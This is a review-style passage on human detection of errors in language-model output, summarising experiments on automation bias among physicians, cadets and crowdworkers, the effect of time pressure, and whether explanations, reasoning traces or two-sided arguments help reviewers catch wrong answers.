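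Close reading does little to help experts detect errors in details their training doesn't cover. Vaccination guidance changes often, so a physician who learned last year's version may read outdated advice carefully and still agree with it. Experts also have to look up facts about a particular case, such as the notice period in a lease or the date of a patient's last blood test, just as anyone else would. Expertise still helps them decide what to look up, since a lawyer knows that a wrong notice period matters more than a misspelled street name.

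This may be why the experts in *EduPanel* caught four-point rating errors nearly twice as often as two-point ones. A rating that is far off conflicts with what any experienced teacher knows, but teachers disagree with one another by smaller amounts.

### Experience with AI tools

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians in the trial had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write requests to them and how to evaluate their output critically.

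The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose the patients described in six short written vignettes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional medical resources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered, error-free recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

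| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

These scores are averages over all six vignettes. If the bad advice lowered scores only in the three vignettes that contained it, the drop in those three was about twice as large, or 28 points in the reasoning score and 37 points in the first-choice diagnosis. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably even larger.

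The trial shows that a model's errors can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have done even worse. No group worked without AI either, so the 14-point difference is between physicians given bad advice and physicians given good advice. The difference between bad advice and no advice could have been smaller.

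*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a later trial of the same design. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six vignettes with recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the vignettes contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw information about how accurate the recommendations were likely to be, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Both groups received the flawed advice, so the trial doesn't repeat the original comparison, and the 14-point drop has not yet been directly replicated.

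*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides broader evidence on experience with AI, though it did not test a language model. It reports an experiment on national security decisions with 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

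Horowitz and Kahn built an index of AI background from a short quiz on AI, questions about how much people had heard about it, and their experience with programming and AI applications. The chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. Under this interpretation, novices distrust AI, people with some experience trust it too much, and those with the most experience have learned its limits.

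The curve supports this only in part, because switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. A person who ignored all advice would never switch and would miss every useful correction. Better evidence comes from participants who had done poorly in the practice rounds. When advice could change whether their answer was right, their accuracy was about 50% among those with the least AI background and nearly 70% among those with the most. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the top of the index represents few people.

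Skill at the task mattered, as well as familiarity with AI. Participants who got all five practice pictures right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

### Soldiers, officers and intelligence analysts

The aircraft experiment tested civilians, although its subject was military. Kahn and Horowitz later repeated it with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, which trains future army officers. Their paper with Resnick Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared 236 cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

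The main comparison used only the easier pictures, where participants could check the advice against a guide to the shapes of wings and tails. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to it (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1), compared with 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) for the civilians. The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time if the researchers had described it as extensively tested and 4.6% if they had described it as still in testing, while the civilians made almost no distinction.

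Military training is only one possible reason for the gap. The cadets got 77% of their practice answers right, compared with 52% for the civilians, which is about what guessing would produce. The cadets also knew more about AI. Adjusting for practice scores and AI background did not remove the gap, but other differences were harder to adjust for. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI a common topic of conversation, and the cadets took it in May 2025. The cadets were all at one American academy and mostly men, while the civilians came from nine countries and were mostly women.

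The study also reports that the two groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44% and 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. These figures are doubtful, so they are not good evidence that distrust is the bigger problem. The 236 cadets each saw five easy pictures and got AI advice on four ninths of them, which should have produced about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it apparently includes nearly all of them, even those where the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly, got matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

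The same problem affects the rates for wrong advice, because a participant who had already chosen the wrong answer couldn't switch to it. Both groups therefore probably gave up correct answers at rates higher than 8.3% and 18.2%. The civilians started with fewer correct answers, so a corrected comparison would probably favour the cadets even more.

Participants in the experiment saw a one-off recommendation to call an aircraft friendly or hostile. They did not use a chatbot, although Defense One (2026) wrote that the cadets were less than half as likely as the public "to trust a mistaken chatbot". Participants could verify the recommendation in seconds, whereas an officer reading a model's summary of forty field reports would have to find the doubtful claim and then the report that contradicts it.

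Other work on military AI points to distrust as well as overreliance. A study whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) found strong aversion to algorithmic recommendations, especially in attack scenarios with high collateral damage. This aversion may prevent some errors, but people who reject a recommendation because they dislike its consequences haven't necessarily noticed anything wrong with it.

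Armed forces have begun to test language models and other generative AI with their own staff, but these trials have not examined whether experts detect more errors. Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College worked with a language model in planning exercises, according to War on the Rocks. Trials at the US Army War College, with staff officers from US Army Northern Command, found that language models lacked reliable calculation, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, as Military Strategy Magazine reports. In a US Air Force experiment, the best of several AI tools drew up tactical plans faster than military professionals and with fewer errors, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Air Force counted the errors in the finished plans, which measures the tool's accuracy but not whether an officer would have caught the remaining errors.

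No published experiment appears to have measured how often soldiers, officers or intelligence analysts detect factual errors in a language model's output. The closest substitutes are the cadets, who had a simpler aid and a simpler task, and the physicians, who also make urgent decisions from incomplete information. The cadets rarely followed wrong advice, but they had to commit to their own answer before seeing it and had a guide to check it against. Biro's physicians started from finished drafts and missed two thirds of the errors in them. An intelligence officer who receives a model's summary before reading the underlying reports is in a position more like the physicians'.

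## The effect of time limits

Reviewers often have to approve an answer by a certain time. A deadline could lower the detection rate by making reviewers less willing to doubt the model (a change in response bias) or by leaving them too little time to work out whether the answer is right (a loss of sensitivity). A reminder to be sceptical helps only in the first case.

### Thirty seconds per puzzle

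Shaw and Nave tested a time limit in the second of their experiments with reasoning puzzles and a ChatGPT assistant that was wrong about half the time. They randomly assigned 228 of the 485 participants to a 30-second countdown on each puzzle and gave the other 257 unlimited time. Everyone could consult the assistant on six of the seven puzzles. To measure how well people did alone, the researchers withheld the assistant on the remaining puzzle, which they placed at random.

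| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the puzzle without AI | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Puzzles on which people consulted the assistant, when available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Wrong advice followed, once consulted | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Correct advice followed, once consulted | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Correct answers by people who used the assistant at least twice: | | |
| – when the assistant was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |
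| – when the assistant was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |

The time limit barely changed how often people followed wrong advice, yet frequent users of the assistant solved fewer of the puzzles where its advice was wrong. Both can be true because people who reject wrong advice may still answer wrongly or run out of time.

In Shaw and Nave's pooled analysis of their three experiments, people under a time limit replaced wrong advice with the correct answer only 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less than without a limit. They rejected the advice but still got the puzzle wrong 13.8% of the time, about 8 points more. The limit also made it harder for frequent users to solve puzzles without consulting the assistant.

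Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if the participant ran out of time. Those participants had not adopted the assistant's answer either, so timeouts lower the follow rates for both correct and wrong advice and may hide a small rise in deference. The pooled figures imply that people under time pressure adopted about 80% of the wrong answers, compared with about 76% without a limit. The pooled analysis may leave out timeouts, which would explain why its 80% is higher than the 72.3% in the table. If so, people who answered in time followed wrong advice slightly more often than people without a limit.

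Under time pressure in this experiment, people consulted the assistant a little less often and followed its errors at nearly the same rate. The common retelling, that time pressure made people defer to AI more, therefore overstates the result. In the pooled analysis, time pressure did roughly triple the odds of "cognitive surrender" (odds ratio 3.19, p = 0.044), but those odds compare adopted errors with correct replacements. The ratio rose from about 76:18 to about 80:6, almost entirely because correct replacements fell.

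Shaw and Nave also tested whether the time limit affected people's responses to wrong advice differently from their responses to correct advice. They found no significant difference in how often people followed the advice (p = 0.10) or in how accurate they were (p = 0.94). The first result is inconclusive, because its confidence interval runs from a large loss of selectivity to a slight gain. The second is consistent with the limit mainly making the puzzles harder, whether the advice was right or wrong.

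The assistant also helped people cope with the time limit. When it was right, its frequent users solved 71.3% of the puzzles correctly with a 30-second limit, compared with 32.6% for people working alone under the same limit. They also did better than people who worked alone with unlimited time (46.9%). By these figures, frequent users under time pressure would outscore people working alone if the assistant was right more than about 35% of the time. Without a limit, it would have to be right about 44% of the time. These users chose to consult the assistant, so other people might gain less from it. Still, the results suggest that a deadline strengthens the case for giving staff an accurate assistant but makes them less able to correct its errors.

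### Other experiments that varied the time

Kabir and colleagues gave their programmers 20 minutes, and the physicians in the Pakistani trial had 75. Neither study shows the effect of a time limit, because everyone in each study had the same one. Some other experiments varied the time, but most of them did not ask people to check a language model's answers.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) used a simulated AI rather than a language model. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. An on-screen timer counted down from 60 seconds for each alien, but participants could keep working after it reached zero.

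In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Those who saw the recommendation at the start followed 51% of the wrong or second-best recommendations without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13). People who had worked with the timer also kept working faster after it disappeared, which made the comparison less clear. In the second experiment, 316 participants had the timer either throughout or not at all, and those with it followed significantly more bad recommendations (p = 0.008).

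On average, half of those bad recommendations were for a medicine that worked but was not the best. A hurried participant could confirm that the medicine worked and accept it. Swaroop and colleagues count that as overreliance, even though the participant had checked that the medicine worked. In the second experiment, people under time pressure followed fewer bad recommendations if they had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, but they took longer.

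Experts also relied more on advice under time pressure. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from an image-analysis program, which was not a language model. Both times, they worked against a timer for half of the images. On the researchers' measure, average reliance on the program was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it. This measure covers good and bad advice together, so the rise doesn't show that the experts missed more errors. The timer appeared to make experts less likely to accept advice that matched their own earlier mistakes, which was the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

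*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that a deadline can affect how people treat wrong advice. In the study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people do little better than chance. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was a simple text classifier, and the researchers chose the reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, a second also saw highlighted words, and a third saw an explanation written by ChatGPT. On some reviews, participants earned a 50-cent bonus for every correct answer. On others, they earned it only if they also answered within 30 seconds.

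When the AI disagreed with them, participants who had started with the correct answer were less likely to keep it under the deadline. The drop was clearest in the group given ChatGPT's explanations. One participant wrote of the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it".

Greater deference can't be the whole explanation, however. In the group with ChatGPT's explanations, the deadline also made participants less likely to switch to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong. If they had only become more trusting, they would have accepted more of its good advice too. They also lost sensitivity, meaning they became worse at telling good advice from bad.

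The 30-second deadline was also fairly generous, since participants spent an average of about 30 seconds on each review when they had no deadline. With the deadline, they spent an average of only 20 seconds, and Haduong and Smith attribute the drop in performance to rushing. A visible countdown may lower performance even when it leaves enough time for the work.

The effect of time limits varied across these experiments. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work by Cao and colleagues in which time pressure sometimes raised reliance on AI advice and sometimes lowered it, depending on the task and on when the pressure began. Shaw and Nave's experiment is the only one of the four that combined a deadline with wrong answers from a language model, and the deadline's clearest effect was on people's ability to find the right answer. The other three suggest that a deadline can also change how people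 use advice, but none of them directly tested a language model's answers.

### What people do with extra time

If a deadline lowers detection, extending it should raise detection, provided that reviewers spend the extra time checking. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that reviewers will. Its 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept a company's offer over water that it had contaminated. They had seven documents to read, including a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet, and had to write an essay justifying their decision.

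The researchers randomly assigned each participant 10 or 30 minutes for the task. Some had no AI, while others could question GPT-4o about the documents during the first third of the time, the final third or all of it. Participants earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgements of how trustworthy those documents were. They lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. Afterwards, they judged eight statements about the documents, four true and four false.

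| Access to GPT-4o | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Statements judged correctly, 10 minutes | Statements judged correctly, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 51% | 55% |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 50% | 59% |
| Final third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 53% | 55% |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 | 50% | 58% |

When given 10 minutes, people who had the model from the start tended to write better essays than those who began without it, but when given 30 minutes, they tended to write worse ones. This reversal was statistically significant overall, but no group with the model had essay scores significantly different from those of the group without it.

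The extra 20 minutes helped people who began alone much more than people who had the model from the start. Those who began alone added about two arguments each that were not in any of the model's replies to them. Those who had the model from the start added almost none, and they opened few additional documents while writing. With 30 minutes, people who had the model throughout recalled the main ideas of about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people who had no model. People with the model also judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people without it.

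The experiment did not measure error detection, because the researchers planted no errors in the model's replies and found no misrepresented documents when they tested it. The closest measure is the scores on the true and false statements at the end. More time raised those scores by 3 to 9 points, and access to the model made no clear difference, but the scores combine both kinds of statement, so they don't give a detection rate. The results on reading still matter to employers, because a longer deadline won't help much if the reviewer spends it reading the summary instead of the source.

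Using a model can also add to a reader's workload. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) argues that programmers who use AI to understand code must both follow the code and compare the AI's output with their own understanding of it. The paper reports that using the AI took about as much attention with short pieces of code as with long ones. Programmers who knew the language better read more efficiently on their own, but using the AI took about as much attention from them as from other programmers.

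Readers under heavy mental load may rely on the model more. *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted work, found that people used more AI-written content when a response coincided with high mental load. This is only a correlation, and responses to difficult requests may contain more material worth using. Neither study measured how many errors people caught.

### The time it takes to check every claim

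The time needed for a thorough check is easy to underestimate. In an experiment by Si and colleagues, people took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim when they checked it against source passages, and 1.01 minutes when they read a model's explanation instead. Suppose a summary of a long lease makes 30 claims:

- checking all of them against source passages takes 30 × 2.53 = 76 minutes;
- reading an explanation of each takes 30 × 1.01 = 30 minutes.

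At these rates, a reviewer could fully check five summaries against their sources in a seven-hour day, or 13 using explanations. The real times could be longer, because a reviewer at work may first have to find the right passage, or shorter, because someone who has just read the lease can check several claims from memory.

Reading a model's explanation instead of the lease saves 46 minutes but leaves the reviewer without independent evidence. The lease can show that the notice period is six months, whatever the model wrote. If the model that writes the explanation has misread the clause, the explanation may repeat the mistake and give a reason for it. The reviewer can still catch a contradiction or a claim that conflicts with something they know.

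Under a short deadline, the choice between checking the source and reading explanations is less obvious. A reviewer with ten minutes can check about four of the 30 claims against the lease, or read explanations of about ten. If one claim is false and the reviewer picks claims at random, the chance of reaching it is 13% when checking the lease and 33% when reading explanations. Reading explanations would expose more errors if an explanation revealed a false claim more than about 40% as often as the lease did (1.01 ÷ 2.53). It would expose fewer if most explanations repeated the error.

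Reviewers can spend the ten minutes on claims about the most important terms instead of choosing claims at random. This raises the share of all errors caught only if errors are more common in those claims, but the errors that get through do less harm.

### Timers in the laboratory and pressure at work

A short puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a 30-second timer mainly restricts thinking. Someone reviewing a long summary at work also needs time to find and read the source, and a time limit may stop them from looking at the relevant passage at all. The lost time could therefore matter more for documents than it did for puzzles.

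Reviewers at work also have options that the participants lacked. They can ask for more time, send the document late or mark part of it as unchecked. An intelligence officer with ten minutes before a briefing could tell the commander which claims in a model's summary had been checked against the original reports. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, an unfinished puzzle counted as wrong, which gave people a reason to enter an answer.

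The stakes were also low, as in Marcoccia and colleagues' study. Haduong and Smith offered 50 cents for a correct answer given in time, and Swaroop and colleagues offered $3 to the best performer in each group.

Fatigue may work differently from a deadline. The factory inspectors that Stanislaw and Todorov describe usually changed in response bias late in a shift, while the puzzle-solvers mainly became less able to find the right answer. A tired reviewer with plenty of time might therefore need a break, while an alert one with too little time needs fewer claims to check. Interruptions could cause another kind of miss, in which a reviewer returns to the wrong place in a document and skips a paragraph.

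None of the timed experiments above varied fatigue or interruptions. Haduong and Smith suggest further research on multitasking and on differences between experts and lay people, and Shaw and Nave suggest research on mental load and accountability to others. None of these experiments gave people a long model-written document with known errors and varied how long they had to check it. Such an experiment would also need to record which passages people opened, because a reviewer who never reached the false claim needs different help from one who read it and accepted it.

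## The effect of explanations and displayed reasoning

Chatbots usually add supporting details or the steps of a calculation to their answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) call this added material an explanation in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. An explanation in this sense gives reasons to believe the answer, but it doesn't have to describe how the model arrived at it.

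An explanation can make an error easier to find or easier to believe. Suppose a model summarizing a lease says the notice period is three months "because clause 14 sets a three-month period for early termination". A reviewer who has the lease can turn to clause 14 and see within seconds that the period is six months. For a reviewer without the lease, the explanation only makes the claim sound better informed.

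### Explanations of factual claims

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 people recruited through Prolific each judged whether 20 claims, half of them false, were true. Other crowdworkers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One true claim was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

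Sixteen people worked under each of five conditions:

- no help;
- ten paragraphs from Wikipedia that a search program had selected, about 1,900 words in all;
- ChatGPT's verdict on the claim with a short explanation, which it based on the same ten paragraphs;
- both the paragraphs and the explanation;
- two explanations side by side, one for why the claim was true and one for why it was false.

ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table separates these claims from the ones it got wrong. Only the people given the single explanation, with or without the paragraphs, saw ChatGPT's verdict.

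| Help | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was right | Correct judgements when ChatGPT was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | – |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% | – |

People who read ChatGPT's explanation judged 74% of all the claims correctly, compared with 73% for people who read the paragraphs and 59% for people who had no help. Those with the explanation also took less than half as long as those with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

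Each claim was either true or false, so anyone who judged correctly when ChatGPT was wrong had rejected its verdict. This makes the 35% a detection rate. The false alarm rate is 13%, which gives a d′ of 0.7 and a c of 0.8. The detection rate is based on only about 70 judgements, and individuals varied widely.

At the rates in the table, people make more correct judgements overall with explanations than with paragraphs once the model is right more than about 70% of the time. A newer model would presumably exceed 70% easily, and average accuracy would rise. But if people responded to its explanations in the same way, they would still miss more of its errors than people who read the paragraphs.

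Participants also explained in writing how they reached their judgements. Those who followed a wrong explanation most often wrote that it looked convincing, especially when it quoted the Wikipedia paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on the claims ChatGPT got wrong as on the others, which suggests they seldom noticed anything odd.

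Personal knowledge was unreliable. When people rejected a correct explanation, 46% of the reasons they gave were personal knowledge or a guess. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they vaguely remembered a tour of the prison.

Kim and colleagues found a similar effect with a newer model and more people. Their 308 participants answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and saw a reply to each from a fictitious assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared the replies with ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, and the search tool Perplexity. Half of the replies were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included links to sources, in every combination.

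Explanations made people adopt more of Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made them adopt fewer wrong answers and more right ones, though the increase in right ones was smaller than with explanations. One question was whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. The explanation for the correct answer put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 440 million, which makes Brazil's share 48%. A reader can check the division unaided but needs a source to check the populations.

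This result deserves more weight than Huang and Hong's opposite finding for search results, which was based on only two wrong answers. Theta's links also came with the answer, whereas Huang and Hong's participants had to pick the relevant page from a list.

Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was wrong in 13 tasks, and participants adopted the wrong answer in nine of them. Their average confidence in these answers was 6.2 out of 7, compared with 6.0 when they adopted right answers. When participants repeated the tasks and asked ChatGPT for more explanation, with requests such as "Explain step by step", they changed only three of 47 answers.

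Sources were more useful. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT in 11 tasks, and in seven of these they had checked sources. One task asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT used the wrong board size. The participant at first accepted its calculation and found the mistake only after looking at a source.

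### Explanations that contradict themselves

Readers don't need outside knowledge to notice that an explanation contradicts itself. When participants in Si and colleagues' experiment correctly overruled ChatGPT's explanation, 41% of the reasons they gave were contradictions within it. For instance, ChatGPT said it was false that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes had died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant said the explanation "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim".

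Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained contradictions. Participants adopted those answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. However, the contradictions arose naturally, so people may have been reacting to something else about those three questions.

A later experiment with Theta ruled this out by using both contradictory and consistent explanations for the same questions. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether short videos about language models change people's beliefs about them. In their second study, 604 American adults also answered eight of Theta's questions. Every reply had an explanation, and half of the right replies and half of the wrong ones contradicted themselves. For example,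 one wrong reply stated that nobody can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then called it a popular dive site open all year.

Participants gave the same answer as Theta 85% of the time when its explanation was consistent and 62% of the time when it wasn't. Contradictions made people more wary, but most still adopted the answer. When the explanation was inconsistent, the share fell to 57% among those who had first watched a video that presented language models as machines.

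Overall, participants adopted 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.056), and people tend to get these questions wrong anyway. The figures give no sign that participants could tell which answers were wrong. Contradictions couldn't have helped them, because the researchers had put just as many into the right answers as into the wrong ones.

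In ordinary use, a contradiction in an explanation is a sign of error only if contradictions are more common when the answer is wrong. They were in the replies that Kim and colleagues used, where three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction and none of the explanations for right answers did. But a reader who noticed every contradiction would still have caught only a quarter of the wrong answers. If newer models contradict themselves less often, readers will have fewer of these clues.

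### Reasoning traces

Many recent models generate a long intermediate text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a summary of it. Palod and colleagues cite research in which traces did not always reflect what the model had computed, even though a trace looks like a record of how the model worked out the answer. They also cite work in which the correctness of the trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer.

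Their own experiment tested whether people judge answers better when they can see the reasoning. They recruited high-school graduates who knew enough science to follow an explanation but, in most cases, not enough to solve the engineering entrance-exam problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 participants.

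One group saw only the answers. Others saw the full trace, a summary of it, or an explanation that another model wrote afterwards to justify the answer. The last group saw a *two-sided explanation*, with arguments for and against the answer. The d′ values in the table come from applying the usual formula to the published rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ |
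|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.6 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.4 |
| After-the-fact explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.4 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and after-the-fact explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it improved people's ability to tell them apart (d′) at least as much as the two-sided explanation did.

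According to the paper, participants who saw no explanations had high false trust because they knew too little to judge an answer on its own. But this implies that the explanations gave the other groups useful information for judging the answers.

The after-the-fact explanation comes closest to the pattern Si and colleagues found, because it raised acceptance of wrong answers, but only by 4 percentage points. Each percentage in the table is based on about 100 judgements and could easily be off by 10 points, so none of the explanations had a clear effect on how many errors people caught.

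People were poor judges of whether an explanation had helped them. They rated 83% of the after-the-fact explanations as helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written them, compared with 57% of the actual traces. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

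### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The clearest evidence that explanations can help comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026). They gave 80 university students ten reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. These questions present a short argument and ask, for example, what would weaken it. Each student also saw ChatGPT-5's answers, six of which were right and four wrong.

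Twenty students saw only the prediction. The others also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability the model assigned to each option. The researchers measured recovery, the share of wrong predictions for which the student chose the correct answer.

| Shown with the prediction | Right predictions adopted | Wrong predictions corrected (recovery) | All questions answered correctly |
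|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw the model's explanation adopted more of its right predictions and corrected more of its wrong ones than students who did not. They were the only group to score above 60%, which is what a student would score by accepting every prediction. They still left more than half of the errors uncorrected, though this includes cases where a student rejected a wrong prediction but chose another wrong option.

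Recovery rose from 22 to 38 corrections out of 80. All of these corrections came from the same four questions, so one or two obviously flawed explanations could have produced much of the difference. The paper also reports the same test statistic for recovery and overall accuracy, which is probably a mistake. The gain in accuracy is large and is supported by further tests, but the statistical support for the gain in recovery is less certain.

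In the same paper, explanations had no comparable effect on visual puzzles called RAVEN matrices, in which students choose the picture that completes a grid of shapes. One hundred students solved ten puzzles each, and the AI's predictions were again right for six of the ten. Students without AI got 25% right, compared with 54% to 61% in the four groups with it. No kind of help was clearly better than the prediction alone.

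Students who read a written explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16% of its wrong predictions, while students who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the wrong predictions they were shown. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers compared all the groups (p = 0.055). The probabilities came from a different model, so the two groups did not see the same wrong predictions.

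Another 27 students took each puzzle in stages, which separated the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. They answered alone, then saw the model's prediction, then saw either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the picture that had most influenced the model. They could revise their answer each time. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after the prediction and was 49% after the explanation. On puzzles where the model was wrong, accuracy was 34% both before and after the explanation. Average confidence rose from 3.6 to 3.8 out of 5 after the explanation.

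Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations suit verbal arguments better than visual puzzles, because a student has to translate an explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. The quality of the explanations may also matter. ChatGPT-5 wrote the explanations for the LSAT questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote those for the puzzles and sometimes had such trouble counting shapes that the researchers gave it the numbers. The experiments changed both the task and the model, so they can't show which made the difference.

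### Arguments for both answers

Two-sided explanations are meant to keep readers from being persuaded by a single line of argument. In Si and colleagues' experiment, they raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT's ordinary explanation got wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims that it got right.

If we count any judgement that differed from ChatGPT's verdict as a rejection, the second explanation made people less inclined to side with ChatGPT (c fell from 0.8 to 0.2) but hardly better at telling when it was wrong (d′ rose from 0.7 to 0.8). At these rates, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the model were wrong more than 40% of the time.

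Participants explained in written comments how they chose between the two sides. In 42% of cases they compared how convincing the arguments were, and one participant distrusted an argument that seemed to be "trying too hard". In 27% they noticed that both explanations supported the same verdict, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for the other one. That was a useful clue, but a more capable model might argue for both verdicts, which would remove it.

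When ChatGPT did argue for the wrong side, it sometimes invented evidence. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers for career wins, the explanation in favour gave his rank as third and the one against correctly gave it as fifth. A reader who didn't know the rankings couldn't tell which explanation was right.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Each participant answered four two-option questions and could discuss them with GPT-3.5. The researchers had asked the model every question beforehand and chosen the set so that its own guess was right for three of the four. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation.

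People who read both arguments did better on the question the model had guessed wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs confirmation. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by adopting all of the model's guesses.

The arguments seem to have worked partly by weakening the model's influence in general. During the conversation, the odds that participants gave to the model's guess rose about threefold among those who had read both arguments and about fivefold among those who had not. This difference was not clearly larger when the guess was wrong, which again suggests a change in response bias. But Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when the guess was right.

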